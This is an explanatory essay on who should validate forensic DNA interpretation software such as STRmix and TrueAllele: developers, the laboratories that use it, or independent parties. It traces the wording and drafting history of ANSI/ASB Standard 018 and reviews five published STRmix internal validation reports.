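# Who should audit AI systems: laboratories, developers or third parties, and what happens when a standard does not say

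## Audits, validation and the three possible auditors

An audit of an AI system assesses it against stated expectations so that someone answers for the result. This is difficult in practice when the organisation that uses a system did not build it. For example, a crime laboratory buys a program that interprets DNA evidence. A technical standard requires the laboratory to validate the program, which means testing where it works and where it fails, before using it on real cases. The testing will occupy trained staff for a long time. The developer, which knows the program best and has already tested it, offers to do the work instead.

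Whether the laboratory should accept depends on what the testing is for. The developer seems well placed to check whether the program's mathematics is right. But if the aim is to find out whether this laboratory's analysts get trustworthy answers from the program, with their own instruments and habits, the developer would be testing with different analysts and perhaps different instruments. Any deployer (an organisation that uses someone else's system, such as a hospital with a bought-in diagnostic program) faces a similar choice. DNA software is a good main example because the user's part in the result is easy to see.

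### One DNA mixture, from swab to courtroom

Probabilistic genotyping software compares how well a DNA sample fits competing accounts of who contributed to it. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) dates its first appearance in a US courtroom to 2009, with the program TrueAllele. By March 2025, the creators of STRmix, the other leading program, reported that 91 US laboratories used it and that it had been used in more than 690,000 criminal cases worldwide.

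Laboratories want such software because their chemistry is now sensitive enough to produce a DNA profile from a few skin cells, and a swab that picks up a few skin cells often picks up several people's. Butler, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, a review from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compare such a mixture to overlapping fingerprints, where all the ridges are present but it may not be clear which ridge belongs to which print.

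Suppose an analyst swabs the grip of a pistol. The laboratory examines places in the genome called markers, and at each one a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. At one marker the swab shows four alleles, labelled 12, 14, 15 and 17, so at least two people left DNA. The suspect has 12 and 14. The analyst must tell the software how many people contributed, and enters two.

The software compares two accounts. In the first, H₁, the suspect and one unknown person contributed. In the second, H₂, two unknown people did. Gill, Benschop and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, give the general formula, in which O stands for the observed data and each Sⱼ is one possible set of genotypes (pairs of alleles) for the contributors:

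LR = ( Σⱼ Pr(O | Sⱼ) × Pr(Sⱼ | H₁) ) ÷ ( Σⱼ Pr(O | Sⱼ) × Pr(Sⱼ | H₂) )

The likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. In each product, the first factor is a weight for how well that set of genotypes would explain the measured signal. The second depends on how common the alleles are in the population.

In an invented example, each of the four alleles has a frequency of one in ten, and every set of genotypes that accounts for all four gets weight 1. If the suspect contributed, the unknown person must have 15 and 17, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.02. If two unknown people contributed, they can share out the alleles in six ways, each with probability 0.02 × 0.02, for a total of 0.0024. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 ÷ 0.0024, or about 8. More advanced programs, such as STRmix, also use the height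 of the signal peaks. If 12 and 14 are tall while 15 and 17 are short, it is no longer plausible that one person had 12 and 15. Only two of the six ways remain, and the ratio rises to 25. The models treat markers as independent, so the software multiplies the ratios across all markers, and the product can become enormous. In one exercise with STRmix that Gill and colleagues describe, 176 responses for a single sample ranged from about 10^28 to 10^29.

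All of this depends on the analyst being right that there were two contributors. Counting contributors is hard, because people share alleles and a faint contributor may be barely detectable. If the number entered is too low, the software may exclude someone who did leave DNA, because no set of genotypes has room for that person. Gill and colleagues, who include a scientist from the New Zealand institute behind STRmix, report that nine of the 173 responses for the exercise's other sample were false exclusions, which arose when participants entered one contributor too few. The remaining answers varied by a factor of about 200, mostly because participants had used different settings in the program that prepares the data for STRmix. A test in which someone enters the true number of contributors would never reveal the false exclusions that come from undercounting.

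Most individual results also have no known correct answer to check against. Butler and colleagues write that "there is no single, true likelihood ratio" for any given sample, because analysts reasonably start from different assumptions and protocols. Testers can check the arithmetic by hand only on simple samples. For the rest, they prepare mixtures from known people and count how often the software supports the presence of contributors and the absence of non-contributors.

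If the case goes to trial, the judge may first hold an admissibility hearing on whether the evidence is reliable enough for a jury, and the laboratory's own test results can weigh heavily at that hearing. If the judge admits the evidence, the jury hears the ratio. The ratio is not the probability that the suspect held the pistol, and it does not show how or when the DNA got there.

### Developmental and internal validation

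Forensic scientists divide the testing of a DNA method into two parts. The definitions that matter most for this software are in ANSI/ASB Standard 018, *Standard for Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2020). The American Academy of Forensic Sciences (AAFS) Standards Board publishes the standard, and the American National Standards Institute approved it.

Developmental validation comes first. It gathers test data to show that the program's settings, formulae and algorithms perform as expected, and it should identify any known limitations. The developer usually does it, though another laboratory may. Internal validation gathers test data "within the laboratory" to check that the system works there and its settings are appropriate, and to find its limits. *Standards for Forensic DNA Testing Labs*, an earlier FBI text, made the same distinction for DNA methods in general, with developmental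 validation for new methods and internal validation to show that an established method performs as expected in a particular laboratory.

A program that has passed the first round still needs the second, partly because of the analyst's input and partly because laboratories differ in equipment, protocols and samples. Butler and colleagues use the term "factor space" for the variables that make a mixture easy or hard: the number of contributors, their proportions, how many alleles they share, and the amount and quality of the DNA. Performance in one region of that space is poor evidence of performance in another. They think it inappropriate to apply a general statement about the software's reliability to a specific case, and ask instead for data from known samples of similar complexity.

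A laboratory's internal validation should therefore show the kinds of sample for which the laboratory has demonstrated acceptable performance. Jin and colleagues use the established term "operational range" for these. If a laboratory tested only mixtures of up to four people, its own data give it no grounds for reporting on a mixture of five, even if the developer has published good results for five. Federal judges have excluded results because they fell outside a laboratory's range.

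### Validation, verification, audit, certification

Outside forensics, these words have fairly settled meanings. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a common vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), for all kinds of checks that something meets specified requirements. It calls the thing being checked the "object", which may be a product, a process, a person or an organisation.

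Validation and verification both confirm, by objective evidence, that the object meets its requirements. Validation concerns plausibility "for a specific intended use or application". Verification concerns truthfulness, and ISO/IEC links it to claims about events that have already happened or results already obtained. For example, a laboratory validates STRmix when it asks whether the software will work for the four-person mixtures it expects next year, and a reviewer verifies a developer's reported 1% error rate by recounting the errors.

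An audit is the process of obtaining relevant information about an object and evaluating it objectively to determine how far the object meets a set of requirements. The requirements must exist beforehand so that the auditor knows what information to collect. Certification, unlike an audit, is a statement, in which an outside body formally attests that someone has demonstrated conformity. When a supplier makes the statement about its own product, it is called a declaration. ISO/IEC notes that there is no corresponding word for a statement by the customer. A laboratory that has tested a purchased program and found it fit for use is in this position.

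### First, second and third parties

The same vocabulary classifies assessments by who performs them. In a first-party assessment, the assessor is the person or organisation that provides the object being assessed, or that is itself the object. In a second-party assessment, the assessor has a user interest in the object, as a purchaser does. In a third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the object.

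An outside consultant who acts on behalf of the provider and under its control is still performing a first-party assessment, and one under the purchaser's control is performing a second-party assessment. ISO/IEC also lists some regulators and consumer advocacy organisations as second parties because they represent users, although most people would think of both as outsiders.

Whether an assessor is a first, second or third party depends on its relation to what it is assessing, so the same assessor can be a different party in different assessments. A laboratory is a second party when it tests software it has bought from a developer. It becomes a first party when it examines how its own analysts use that software, because it is then assessing its own process.

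| Assessor | Object: the software as supplied | Object: the laboratory's use of it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | First party | First party, on the more natural reading |
| Laboratory | Second party | First party |
| Accreditation body | Not what it accredits | Third party, as part of assessing the laboratory |
| Outside expert with no stake, whom neither side controls | Third party | Third party |

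The developer's place in the right-hand column needs justification. If the laboratory commissions the developer to do its internal validation and controls the work, the rule about consultants applies, and the laboratory is assessing itself through a contractor. If the developer controls the study, it is a designer assessing a process built around its own product, and ISO/IEC gives designers of the object as an example of first parties. Calling the developer a third party would let a company count as an outsider while testing its own program, though a very literal reader could argue for this because the developer did not design the laboratory's process and is independent of the laboratory.

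Accreditation bodies examine organisations, and in ISO/IEC vocabulary accreditation applies only to those that do testing, certification or similar work. For example, ANAB's *Scope of Accreditation* for the Center for Human Identification in Fort Worth, Texas, records accreditation since December 2010 to ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, as well as accreditation to the FBI's quality standards. This shows that the laboratory meets those standards, but not that a particular DNA program gives sound answers.

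Outside experts are harder to classify as a group, because their category depends on who controls them and what interest they serve. A statistician working under the developer's direction is a first party, even if a university employs them. An expert for the defence fits none of the three categories well, because the defendant neither supplies nor uses the software, yet may go to prison based on its output. The consumer advocate is perhaps the nearest equivalent, which would make the defence expert a second party.

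### Whether internal validation is an audit

Jin and colleagues treat internal validation studies as audits. They borrow a definition from Birhane and colleagues, who study AI accountability, in which an audit is "any independent assessment of an identified audit target" that measures the target against stated expectations and has accountability as its aim. Validation studies fit this definition reasonably well. The target is the program, and the expectations concern its accuracy and how often it supports the wrong conclusion. The results also have consequences, since they should limit what the laboratory does in casework and can decide what a jury hears. Jin and colleagues add that people inside or outside the organisation that built a system may audit it. The requirement of independence fits less well, because a laboratory is independent of the company that sold it the program, but hardly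 of its own analysts and procedures, or of its wish to start using a program it has paid for.

Many people in forensic DNA work would dispute calling software validation an audit, and some of the field's documents support them. In the FBI's *Quality Assurance Standards for DNA Databasing Laboratories* (2025), which cover laboratories that profile identified people for the national DNA database, an audit is "an on-site inspection" of whether a laboratory fulfils specified requirements. The audit team must include someone who has completed the FBI's auditor training course. Validation has a separate chapter. The cover of a 2020 FBI audit form for laboratories that handle crime-scene evidence has boxes for whether the audit was external or internal and whether it accompanied an accreditation assessment. In the foreword to Standard 018, the AAFS Standards Board likewise explains that a provision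 with the word "shall" is mandatory and "can be audited for compliance". On this view, the laboratory validates the software and an auditor then inspects the laboratory, so calling validation an audit confuses two separate steps.

The Board's definition of validation refers to a process meeting its "predetermined specifications". This weakens the further objection that validation is exploratory and is meant to discover where a method fails, whereas an auditor measures against requirements that already exist.

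The dispute is partly about what "audit" means. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) observe that audits in various fields serve both to describe what is happening inside a system and to verify that it meets requirements, a definition broad enough for either usage. The broad sense is more useful for deciding who should do the work because it covers the experiments themselves, which a developer offers to take over. But the forensic usage preserves a useful distinction between validating software and checking the record of that validation, since an inspector can confirm that a laboratory has a complete validation on file without running any samples through the software.

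## What the DNA software standard says about who must act

Nearly every requirement in Standard 018 contains the mandatory word "shall", but the grammatical subject varies. The subject is the laboratory in some sentences and a validation study in others, and a few sentences mention no person or organisation at all. An inspector checking a laboratory's validation record against the standard can therefore tell who has to act only when the laboratory is the subject.

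The standard began as OSAC's *Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2016). OSAC, the Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science, is a US body whose committees draft standards for other organisations to develop and publish. Six of the twelve working group members came from crime laboratories, and none listed a DNA software company as an employer. The AAFS Standards Board then revised the draft over several rounds of comments and published its responses to them. The 2020 edition is still current, although the Board's *ASB Newsletter* (2025) listed a revision among newly approved projects.

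### Clauses about laboratories, studies and developers

The AAFS Standards Board set out the requirements in clauses 4 and 5. The table shows whom or what each clause names.

| Clause | Named actor or subject | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | The laboratory | Validate the system before using it on casework |
| 4.1.1 | The developer, or another laboratory or agency | May conduct developmental validation |
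| 4.1.2 | Developmental validation studies | Address accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision across the samples likely in casework |
| 4.1.3 | Internal validation studies | Address the same four properties with "internally generated" samples that represent the laboratory's casework |
| 4.1.4 | Internal validation studies, with parameters chosen by the laboratory | Evaluate inputs that vary from run to run |
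| 4.1.5 | Internal validation studies | Evaluate several competing accounts of a sample, and consider the effect of a wrong number of contributors |
| 4.1.6 | The laboratory | Evaluate which sample types to test, and how many samples of each |
| 4.2 | Nobody | Publish the underlying science in peer-reviewed journals |
| 4.3 | Nobody | Derive interpretation protocols from internal validation |
| 4.4 | Nobody, except that the laboratory must justify a decision not to test | Assess changes to software, computers and laboratory processes |
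| 4.5 | The laboratory | Document and keep the studies it conducts |
| 4.6 | The laboratory | Have a way to record the settings used in each analysis |
| 4.7 | The laboratory | Verify its settings on fresh data |
| 5 | The laboratory's DNA technical leader | Review and approve the documentation |

Most of the tasks that the standard assigns to the laboratory by name involve making decisions and keeping records. Clause 4.7 is an exception, because it requires the laboratory to test its settings on data that it did not use to establish them. Annex A, which expands on the clauses, explains that laboratories calibrate the software with historical data, ideally their own, so testing it on data not used in calibration gives a more realistic picture of whether it is ready for casework.

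The main experiments are in clauses 4.1.3 to 4.1.5, where the grammatical subject is "the study". The clauses require accuracy to be measured by checking the program's answers against a hand calculation or another program. They also require measurements of how well the program supports the presence of true contributors (sensitivity) and the absence of everyone else (specificity), and how much its answers vary when it analyses the same data again (precision). The effect of entering the wrong number of contributors, the mistake behind the false exclusions in the STRmix exercise, must also be considered. Each of these is a requirement without a named actor, meaning a rule that states what must be done but not who must do it. Clause 4.1.4 comes close to naming one, since it leaves the choice of parameters to the laboratory, but it does not explicitly assign the laboratory the task of testing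 them.

The standard never uses "shall" with the developer as the subject. Clause 4.1.1 permits the developer to conduct developmental validation, and under the foreword a laboratory "may choose to adopt and reference" studies that someone else has performed.

### Whether a developer may run internal validation

Under clause 4.1.1, developmental validation "shall not replace internal validation", so a laboratory cannot start casework with only the developer's published study on file. The clause leaves open whether the developer could also run the internal study.

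Clause 4.1 tells the laboratory to validate the system. Under clause 4.1.1, validation includes both developmental and internal studies, and the laboratory can adopt the developer's work for the developmental part. So "validate" in clause 4.1 cannot mean that the laboratory must run every test itself, and may mean only that it must make sure someone has.

Other parts of the standard better support the stricter reading. The standard expressly permits developers to do developmental validation but gives no such permission for internal validation, which suggests that the drafters did not expect developers to do it. The definition of internal validation also places the testing "within the laboratory". The foreword says that "each laboratory will need to perform internal studies", although "will need to" is neither the "shall" of a requirement nor the "should" of a recommendation. The strongest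 evidence is in Annex A, where the note on clause 4.1.3 says that "the laboratory shall perform sufficient studies" to address variability in DNA testing, data analysis and user input. That annex is mandatory. When a commenter asked whether a "shall" in the annex should move into the main text, the AAFS Standards Board replied that the annex was normative and the sentence was already a requirement.

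Even this sentence can be read in more than one way. It comes in a passage about how many studies are enough, and an organisation can be said to perform a study when it commissions one. Suppose a laboratory mixes DNA from known volunteers, runs the mixtures on its own instruments and sends the data files to the developer. The developer's staff enter a figure for the number of contributors to each sample, run the software and write the report. The laboratory has approved the sample types and parameters, and its technical leader reads and signs the report.

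A lenient assessor could pass this arrangement because the laboratory generated the samples internally, acquired the DNA data on its own premises and made the choices that the standard reserves for it. A strict assessor would object that the likelihood ratios are also test data, that nobody obtained them within the laboratory, and that the laboratory did not perform the study. Either way, the report would contain no evidence of how well the laboratory's own analysts count contributors.

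Jin and colleagues deliberately read the standard leniently to find the weakest practice its wording would allow. They think the drafters had in mind laboratories working alone but did not prohibit audits by developers. For clause 4.1, they checked whether the laboratory had, according to the report, "at least some part in conducting or reviewing" the study. For the Annex A sentence on sufficient studies, they checked whether the study used at least two samples and captured some source of variability, but not who had performed it. This lenient reading makes the standard look somewhat more permissive than it is. They acknowledge that accreditation assessors may read the requirements differently.

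The Board's parent body, AAFS, describes the division of work more plainly. In its 2023 *Factsheet for ANSI/ASB Standard 018*, it writes that the validation studies are "to be conducted and retained by" the developer and the laboratory that uses the software. This supports the stricter reading only weakly, because AAFS does not specify who must do which of the two kinds of study, and it warns on the same page that its factsheets do not interpret any part of a standard.

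A developer can easily answer clauses addressed to laboratories. Cybergenetics (2023), the company behind TrueAllele, published a statement of compliance that goes through Standard 018 paragraph by paragraph, and said it applied to all TrueAllele laboratories. Under clause 4.1, on the laboratory's duty to validate, the company cited more than 40 validation studies by itself and others. Under clause 4.7, which requires the laboratory to verify its own settings, it described the testing it does before distributing new software. Under clause 5, on approval by the laboratory's technical leader, it cited its own compliance statement.

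Cybergenetics has reasons for answering this way. It interprets DNA evidence in real cases as well as selling software, and it argues that requirements for crime laboratories do not apply to a consultant like itself. It also says that TrueAllele has no analytical or statistical parameters for users to set, although it lists the number of contributors among the settings stored with each analysis. It says that every laboratory performs an internal validation before using TrueAllele in casework, so the document does not show that the company has taken over that work. But testing the software before distribution cannot show that a particular laboratory has checked its own settings. Head, Maxwell and colleagues (2022), who signed one laboratory's *OSAC Registry Compliance Form*, cited a separate verification study from 2021 for clause 4.7.

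### The technical leader's approval

Under clause 5, the laboratory's DNA technical leader, who is responsible for its DNA methods, reviews the documents that demonstrate conformance and gives final approval. In ISO/IEC terms, this is a first-party decision because an officer of the laboratory approves the laboratory's own compliance.

The clause makes the laboratory responsible for accepting a validation, but not for running it. A technical leader could approve a report by either the developer or the laboratory's analysts. The clause uses "will" rather than "shall" for the leader's review of the documents, so under the foreword's definitions the review is not clearly mandatory. In practice, laboratories seem to treat it like any other provision. The Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details* shows that state police laboratories listed it as not yet implemented until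 May 2025.

The drafters also removed the named reviewer from this clause. In OSAC's version, the technical leader signed and dated the documents, and the laboratory then made them available "for review by the assessor". Commenters told the AAFS Standards Board that not every laboratory had a technical leader, and the Board added "(or equivalent)". Another commenter asked who the assessors were, and wanted the documents open to anyone who inquired. The Board responded by deleting "by the assessor", so the published clause doesn't say who the reviewer is. A defence expert could review the documents under this wording, but has no clear right to insist on it.

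### How "by and within the laboratory" became "within the laboratory"

The definition of internal validation might have settled who must act. In 2016, OSAC described it as the accumulation of test data "within the laboratory". But the version the Board released for comment largely swapped the wording of the definitions of internal and developmental validation, so the phrase appeared under developmental validation, where it made little sense.

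One commenter complained to the AAFS Standards Board that a phrase in the standard "suggests that the laboratory must do the work rather than the developers". Another asked the Board to insert "by and within the laboratory" in the definition of internal validation, to distinguish the two kinds of validation. Two more asked for "within the laboratory" or "in the laboratory" in the same definition. The Board gave all three requests to change the definition the same answer: "Accepted as 'within the laboratory'".

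The Board gave no reason for leaving out "by". The record is consistent with two explanations: its members discussed the difference and decided against the stronger wording, or they gave three similar requests the same answer without noticing the difference. The phrase the Board adopted was OSAC's own, so the Board did not weaken an earlier text. The commenter who objected to the phrase under developmental validation evidently took "within the laboratory" to mean that the laboratory does the work, so at least one person involved might have thought "by" redundant.

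The extra word would still have made a difference. A developer's employees can run a validation on a laboratory's premises with its equipment. That study would be done within the laboratory, but it would be much harder to say it was done by the laboratory.

Two other sentences about who does the work also disappeared between 2016 and 2020. OSAC's foreword had allowed laboratories in the same system to share one internal validation if they used a common protocol. When a commenter asked the Board to put this back, it refused, calling the request "Out of scope". That left no guidance on whether one site could rely on another's validation.

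OSAC had also required the people who design and evaluate a validation to understand how to calculate and explain likelihood ratios. The AAFS Standards Board softened this requirement from "shall" to "should". A commenter in the next round objected that nobody without that knowledge was competent to design such a study. According to that round's log for the draft, then called *Validation Standards for Probabilistic Genotyping Systems*, the members discussed the sentence on 17 January 2019 and decided that it "stands without deletion or modification", but the published standard contains no such sentence.

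### The request for independent validation

One commenter in the first round wrote that validation must come from an expert or laboratory "fully independent" of both the developer and the laboratory acquiring the software. The commenter cited the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which had recommended independent review of these programs in 2016, and the IEEE, an engineering body whose standards recommend independent review for software with critical functions.

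The proposed wording was narrower than that opening. It would have let the developer conduct developmental validation "as long as" an organisation independent of both sides also conducted it. Internal validation would not have changed.

The AAFS Standards Board answered "Comment Accepted", but the published clause 4.1.1 has no such condition, so the developer's own developmental study is enough. In the same log, the Board quoted 4.1.1 without the condition when it replied to two other comments. It later added a sentence to the clause in response to the November 2018 comment round, but on a different point. No comment in that round or the next mentions the missing condition. Commenters may have had little chance to raise it, because OSAC (2018) had announced that the Board would accept comments only on revised sections.

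Nothing in the later logs explains the mismatch. The Board mostly wrote "Accept", "Partial accept" or "Reject", so "Comment Accepted" might mean only that it had received the comment. It might also record a real decision that a later editor missed or the members reversed. Answers in the logs did not always reach the final text, as the lost sentence about likelihood ratios shows. The entry is therefore poor evidence of whether the Board endorsed or quietly opposed independent validation.

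### From the developer's full study to a list of sample types

A commenter asked the AAFS Standards Board to delete new wording that required developmental studies to cover the range of scenarios likely in casework. The commenter, who remembered the OSAC discussions, said OSAC had deliberately not required developers to test their programs on every kind of sample. The commenter argued that a manufacturer should not have to validate everything that every customer might want, because one laboratory might test only mixtures of up to three people at standard settings while another might test six-person mixtures with more sensitive methods.

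The Board kept the wording but added clause 4.1.3, under which internal validation may not go beyond the conditions that developmental validation covered. If the developer tested mixtures of DNA from up to four people and a laboratory wants to interpret mixtures from five, someone must first do more developmental validation. The clause does not specify whether that is the developer or the laboratory.

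Jin and colleagues point out that the definition of developmental validation is broad enough to include a laboratory's internal study, which would let laboratories avoid the limit because no internal study could ever exceed it. The origin of the "shall not replace" sentence in clause 4.1.1, the best-known safeguard against relying on the developer's study, counts against that reading. The sentence came partly from a concern about laboratories that do developmental validation themselves, which a commenter raised in the AAFS Standards Board's second round. The commenter argued that the same experiments "cannot serve a dual role" and that internal validation needed additional testing on different data. The Board accepted the request but published only the general sentence, without the requirement for different data.

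A laboratory can respect the limit only if it knows what the developer tested. Another commenter in the second round made this argument and asked that laboratories "shall retain a copy" of the developmental validation. The Board accepted the request in part, pointing to a sentence in the annex that said the laboratory "should" have a summary of the sample types the manufacturer had validated. By publication, "should" had become "shall", which made the summary compulsory.

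In the third round of comments, whose log dates from 30 December 2019, a commenter observed that the sentence about the summary read as if laboratories had to write their own. The commenter suspected that the real intention was to give laboratories access to the study, and proposed that they keep a copy of it that included the summary. The AAFS Standards Board rejected this because rules on keeping documents belonged under clause 4.5. Its response did not address whether a laboratory should have the study, only where the sentence should go.

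The summary required by the annex can be very short. An entry such as "two to four contributors, including degraded samples" would show a laboratory that its four-person mixtures were within the developer's range. The summary need not include how often the program went wrong on such mixtures, which settings the developer used or how many samples the developer ran. It might therefore meet the requirement and still be too little for a laboratory to rely on responsibly.

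It is also not entirely clear which validation studies a laboratory must keep. OSAC's draft required it to keep all internal validation studies. After a commenter asked the Board to add developmental studies by laboratories, clause 4.5 was changed to cover all validation studies "conducted by the laboratory". Read literally, the clause does not require a laboratory to keep an internal validation study that a developer ran. The matching note in Annex A still has the old wording, which covers all internal validation regardless of who did it. Because the annex is mandatory, the note probably closes the gap.

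### Software verification and the worry about prescribing too much

Several commenters wanted a check on the code as well as the results. In engineering, software verification means checking whether a program correctly implements its design, and it may involve reading the code. One commenter told the AAFS Standards Board that verification was critical because nobody knows the right answer for a complex mixture. The standard's accuracy tests cover only simple samples, such as DNA from one person or a straightforward two-person mixture, so they could miss a coding error that affected only five-person mixtures.

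The Board refused to require a separate verification on the grounds that "the verification and validation of the software" already takes place during developmental validation. It added the relevant IEEE standard to the bibliography for information only. This reasoning makes the missing independence condition more important, because the developer may conduct developmental validation alone and a laboratory need keep only a list of the sample types involved.

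The AAFS Standards Board also turned down requests that developers open their source code to defendants or the public, because it considered this outside the standard's scope and thought laboratories should not be the ones to hand over proprietary code. When a commenter in the second round asked again for source code and separate verification, the Board replied that source code "is not necessary to complete an internal validation". That may well be true, but the commenter was concerned about whether the software was sound, which the Board had assigned to developmental validation. In the third round, a commenter who voted for the standard and called the need for it hard to overstate still listed the lack of separate verification among its gaps. The Board referred back to its earlier answers.

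The AAFS Standards Board refused some requests because it wanted to leave laboratories free to design their own tests. Commenters had asked for explicit tests that assume one or two contributors too many, and for mixtures from relatives and from people of various ethnicities. The Board replied that more such requirements would be "overly proscriptive" (evidently meaning "prescriptive"). It adopted some of the suggestions in general terms, including a duty to consider a wrong number of contributors. It refused to set a minimum number of samples because the right number depends on the DNA test and the laboratory's plans. A laboratory might need only a few four-person mixtures to decide not to interpret such samples, but many if it intends to interpret them.

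This argument is reasonable for sample sizes but less persuasive as a general defence of loose wording. One commenter warned that laboratories could fulfil the standard with "wholly inadequate" studies, and Jin and colleagues later concluded much the same. The Board dismissed the comment as non-actionable because it gave no specifics.

The objection to prescriptive rules also has little bearing on who should run the tests. In the logs, the Board raised it against detailed rules on samples and contributor numbers, never against specifying who must do the testing. A rule that the laboratory's own analysts must enter the inputs and run the software would have left each laboratory free to decide which mixtures to test and how many. It would have taken up staff time, a particular burden for small laboratories, but the Board did not give that as a reason.

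## Who carried out the published laboratory audits

Few crime laboratories publish their internal validations, so outsiders can rarely see how a laboratory and a developer divided the work. Jin and colleagues searched the only central public repository they knew of, a voluntary collection run by the American Society of Crime Laboratory Directors, and found five reports, all on STRmix. The reports run to more than 280 pages and come from four laboratories: New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner (2016 and 2021), the Colorado Bureau of Investigation (2018), the Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office (2019) and the Maryland State Police (2024).

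Four laboratories are a small share of the 91 in the United States that use STRmix, and the sample includes no other program. Some public reports are outside the repository, such as the San Diego police laboratory's *Validation and Performance Check* (2019). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also compiled such material in *Summarized Information from Publicly Accessible Validation Studies* (2024). Laboratories that volunteer their reports may be more careful than the rest, or only more confident. The five reports can therefore show that a practice exists, but not how common it is.

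### How all five reports could comply

Jin and colleagues took the sentences in Standard 018 that contain "shall" and concern internal validation, and turned most of them into leniently worded questions. The first author then looked in each report for a passage that would justify a yes. For clause 4.1, the laboratory needed only to have taken some part in conducting or reviewing the study, so a laboratory that had just read and accepted a developer's study would have passed. All five reports had a passage in the introduction that met this test.

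Other requirements were as easy to meet, so all five reports could comply. A report met clause 4.1.6, on the choice of samples, if any part of it claimed that the samples suited the software's intended use, and each report made this claim in its conclusion. Some requirements needed only that a report exist.

This result reflects the wording of the standard more than the quality of the laboratories' work. Three of the reports are older than the standard, and only Maryland claims compliance in its report. Jin and colleagues infer that laboratories would not have had to change much to comply, but this follows only if assessors read the standard as leniently as Jin and colleagues did. They also infer that the laboratories with older reports thought their studies compliant, because none had uploaded an updated report since 2020. That is weak evidence, because uploading is voluntary, and New York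 completed a new validation in 2021 for a later version of the software.

In the second half of the study, the researchers compared the reports with the aims they found in the standard and its factsheet. The most serious shortfall was that no laboratory used its observed errors to rule out any kind of sample. After several false exclusions, Colorado advised its analysts to "exhibit caution". New York (2021) decided to treat any likelihood ratio between 0.001 and 1,000 as uninformative, which limits what the laboratory reports but not which samples it runs.

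The laboratories also rarely specified in advance what would count as acceptable performance. In some of Maryland's tests, the software wrongly supported including up to 1.3% of non-contributors and excluding up to 16% of true contributors. The laboratory concluded that the software had performed "as expected", but it had not given a figure beforehand. The amount of testing varied widely, and no laboratory explained in its report why its samples were enough. To check how much answers changed when the software reanalysed the same data, Maryland used one four-person sample and New York (2021) used eight samples with two to five contributors. Palm Beach relied partly on its validation of an older version of the software. All five checked accuracy only on DNA from one person, although the standard also allows simple two-person mixtures.

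Some of the aims are debatable. For example, the standard's foreword mentions giving a laboratory's customers confidence in the evidence. Jin and colleagues conclude from this that laboratories should test against the error rate their customers consider acceptable, but no clause requires such a test. The criticism about ruling out samples is better supported, because the standard defines internal validation partly as a way to determine the system's limitations.

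Two of the five authors, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this software. The paper discloses this and adds that their experience influenced which practices the team examined. Adams also helped the first author with unclear passages in the reports. A different team might have emphasised other shortcomings, but the reports are public and anyone can check the figures.

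### Evidence that the developer did some of the work

STRmix comes from the Institute of Environmental Science and Research (ESR), a New Zealand government research institute, and Forensic Science South Australia. The clearest evidence of ESR's involvement is in the Colorado state laboratory's report. Jin and colleagues quote its opening memo, in which the laboratory's quality director wrote that ESR "submitted the summary and associated data files" for the validation. The report also carries ESR's copyright notice.

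The memo shows that the developer gave the laboratory data and a written account of the laboratory's own internal validation. It leaves open who prepared the DNA samples, who ran the software and who decided how many contributors to enter. Colorado's analysts may have done all of this and left only the writing to ESR, or the laboratory may have sent ESR its DNA profiles and received finished results. Both arrangements pass the lenient test for clause 4.1, and a court would see either one described as internal validation. According to Forensic Magazine's *Two Colorado Courts Rule Use of STRmix Admissible*, one judge listed the Colorado Bureau of Investigation among the laboratories that had "internally validated" the program.

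New York's 2016 report also has an ESR copyright notice, but no such memo. The notice is weaker evidence because it could have come with a document template. However, ESR's *Estimation of STRmix™ parameters for OCME New York Laboratory* (2016), a companion document on the software's settings, makes a substantial role for ESR more likely. It refers to the New York laboratory in the third person, as having "previously" determined the height at which a signal counts as DNA. It then estimates most of the other settings from the laboratory's data, including a model of how much peak heights vary, fitted to 147 single-person profiles, and ends with a list of recommended defaults. ESR therefore seems to have calibrated the program for New York using data the laboratory had produced.

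The developer knows the model best, which is a good reason to let it do this, but the laboratory still has to check the result. In December 2019, a review of the document found transcription errors and a graph with missing data points. Restoring the points lowered the share of the data inside the expected 95% bounds from 97.2% to 93.5%. The corrections changed no procedures, but by then New York had been using STRmix in casework for almost three years.

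The similarity between reports is the weakest evidence. Jin and colleagues attribute it to a reporting template from the STRmix developers and to guidelines from the Scientific Working Group on DNA Analysis Methods, which helps set guidelines of interest to the FBI. The Colorado, Palm Beach and Maryland reports all cover accuracy in section A, wrong contributor numbers in section F and repeatability in section M. A template may influence which experiments a laboratory thinks of running, but the laboratory can still fill it in entirely with its own work.

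Joint authorship is similarly hard to interpret. *Internal validation of STRmix™*, the FBI laboratory's study by Moretti, Just and colleagues, has eight authors, three of whom (John Buckleton, Jo-Anne Bright and Duncan Taylor) are members of the STRmix team. They may have run analyses, advised on statistics or helped to write the paper.

New York's second report, NYC OCME's *Internal Validation of STRmix™ v2.7 for Fusion 5C/3500xL Data* (2021), describes a different division of work. The laboratory says it made its samples in-house from cheek swabs and had its own analysts examine them. It followed the developer's validation guide, among others, and used two spreadsheets the developer had supplied. One generated simulated profiles of non-contributors. The other did the "by-hand" calculations that the laboratory compared with STRmix's results. If the developer had misunderstood a formula,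 the same mistake could be in both the program and the spreadsheet, and the comparison would not reveal it. The risk is small here because the formulas come from published work and the laboratory printed them in its report. It would be greater for a calculation that only the developer understood.

| Laboratory and year | Evidence of the developer's part | Number of contributors entered in the main tests |
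|---|---|---|
| New York, 2016 | ESR copyright; ESR document on settings | Estimated |
| Colorado, 2018 | Memo on ESR's submission; ESR copyright | Estimated |
| Palm Beach, 2019 | Shared report structure | True number |
| New York, 2021 | Developer's guide and spreadsheets | Estimated by five New York analysts |
| Maryland, 2024 | Shared report structure | True number |

### Whose analysts counted the contributors

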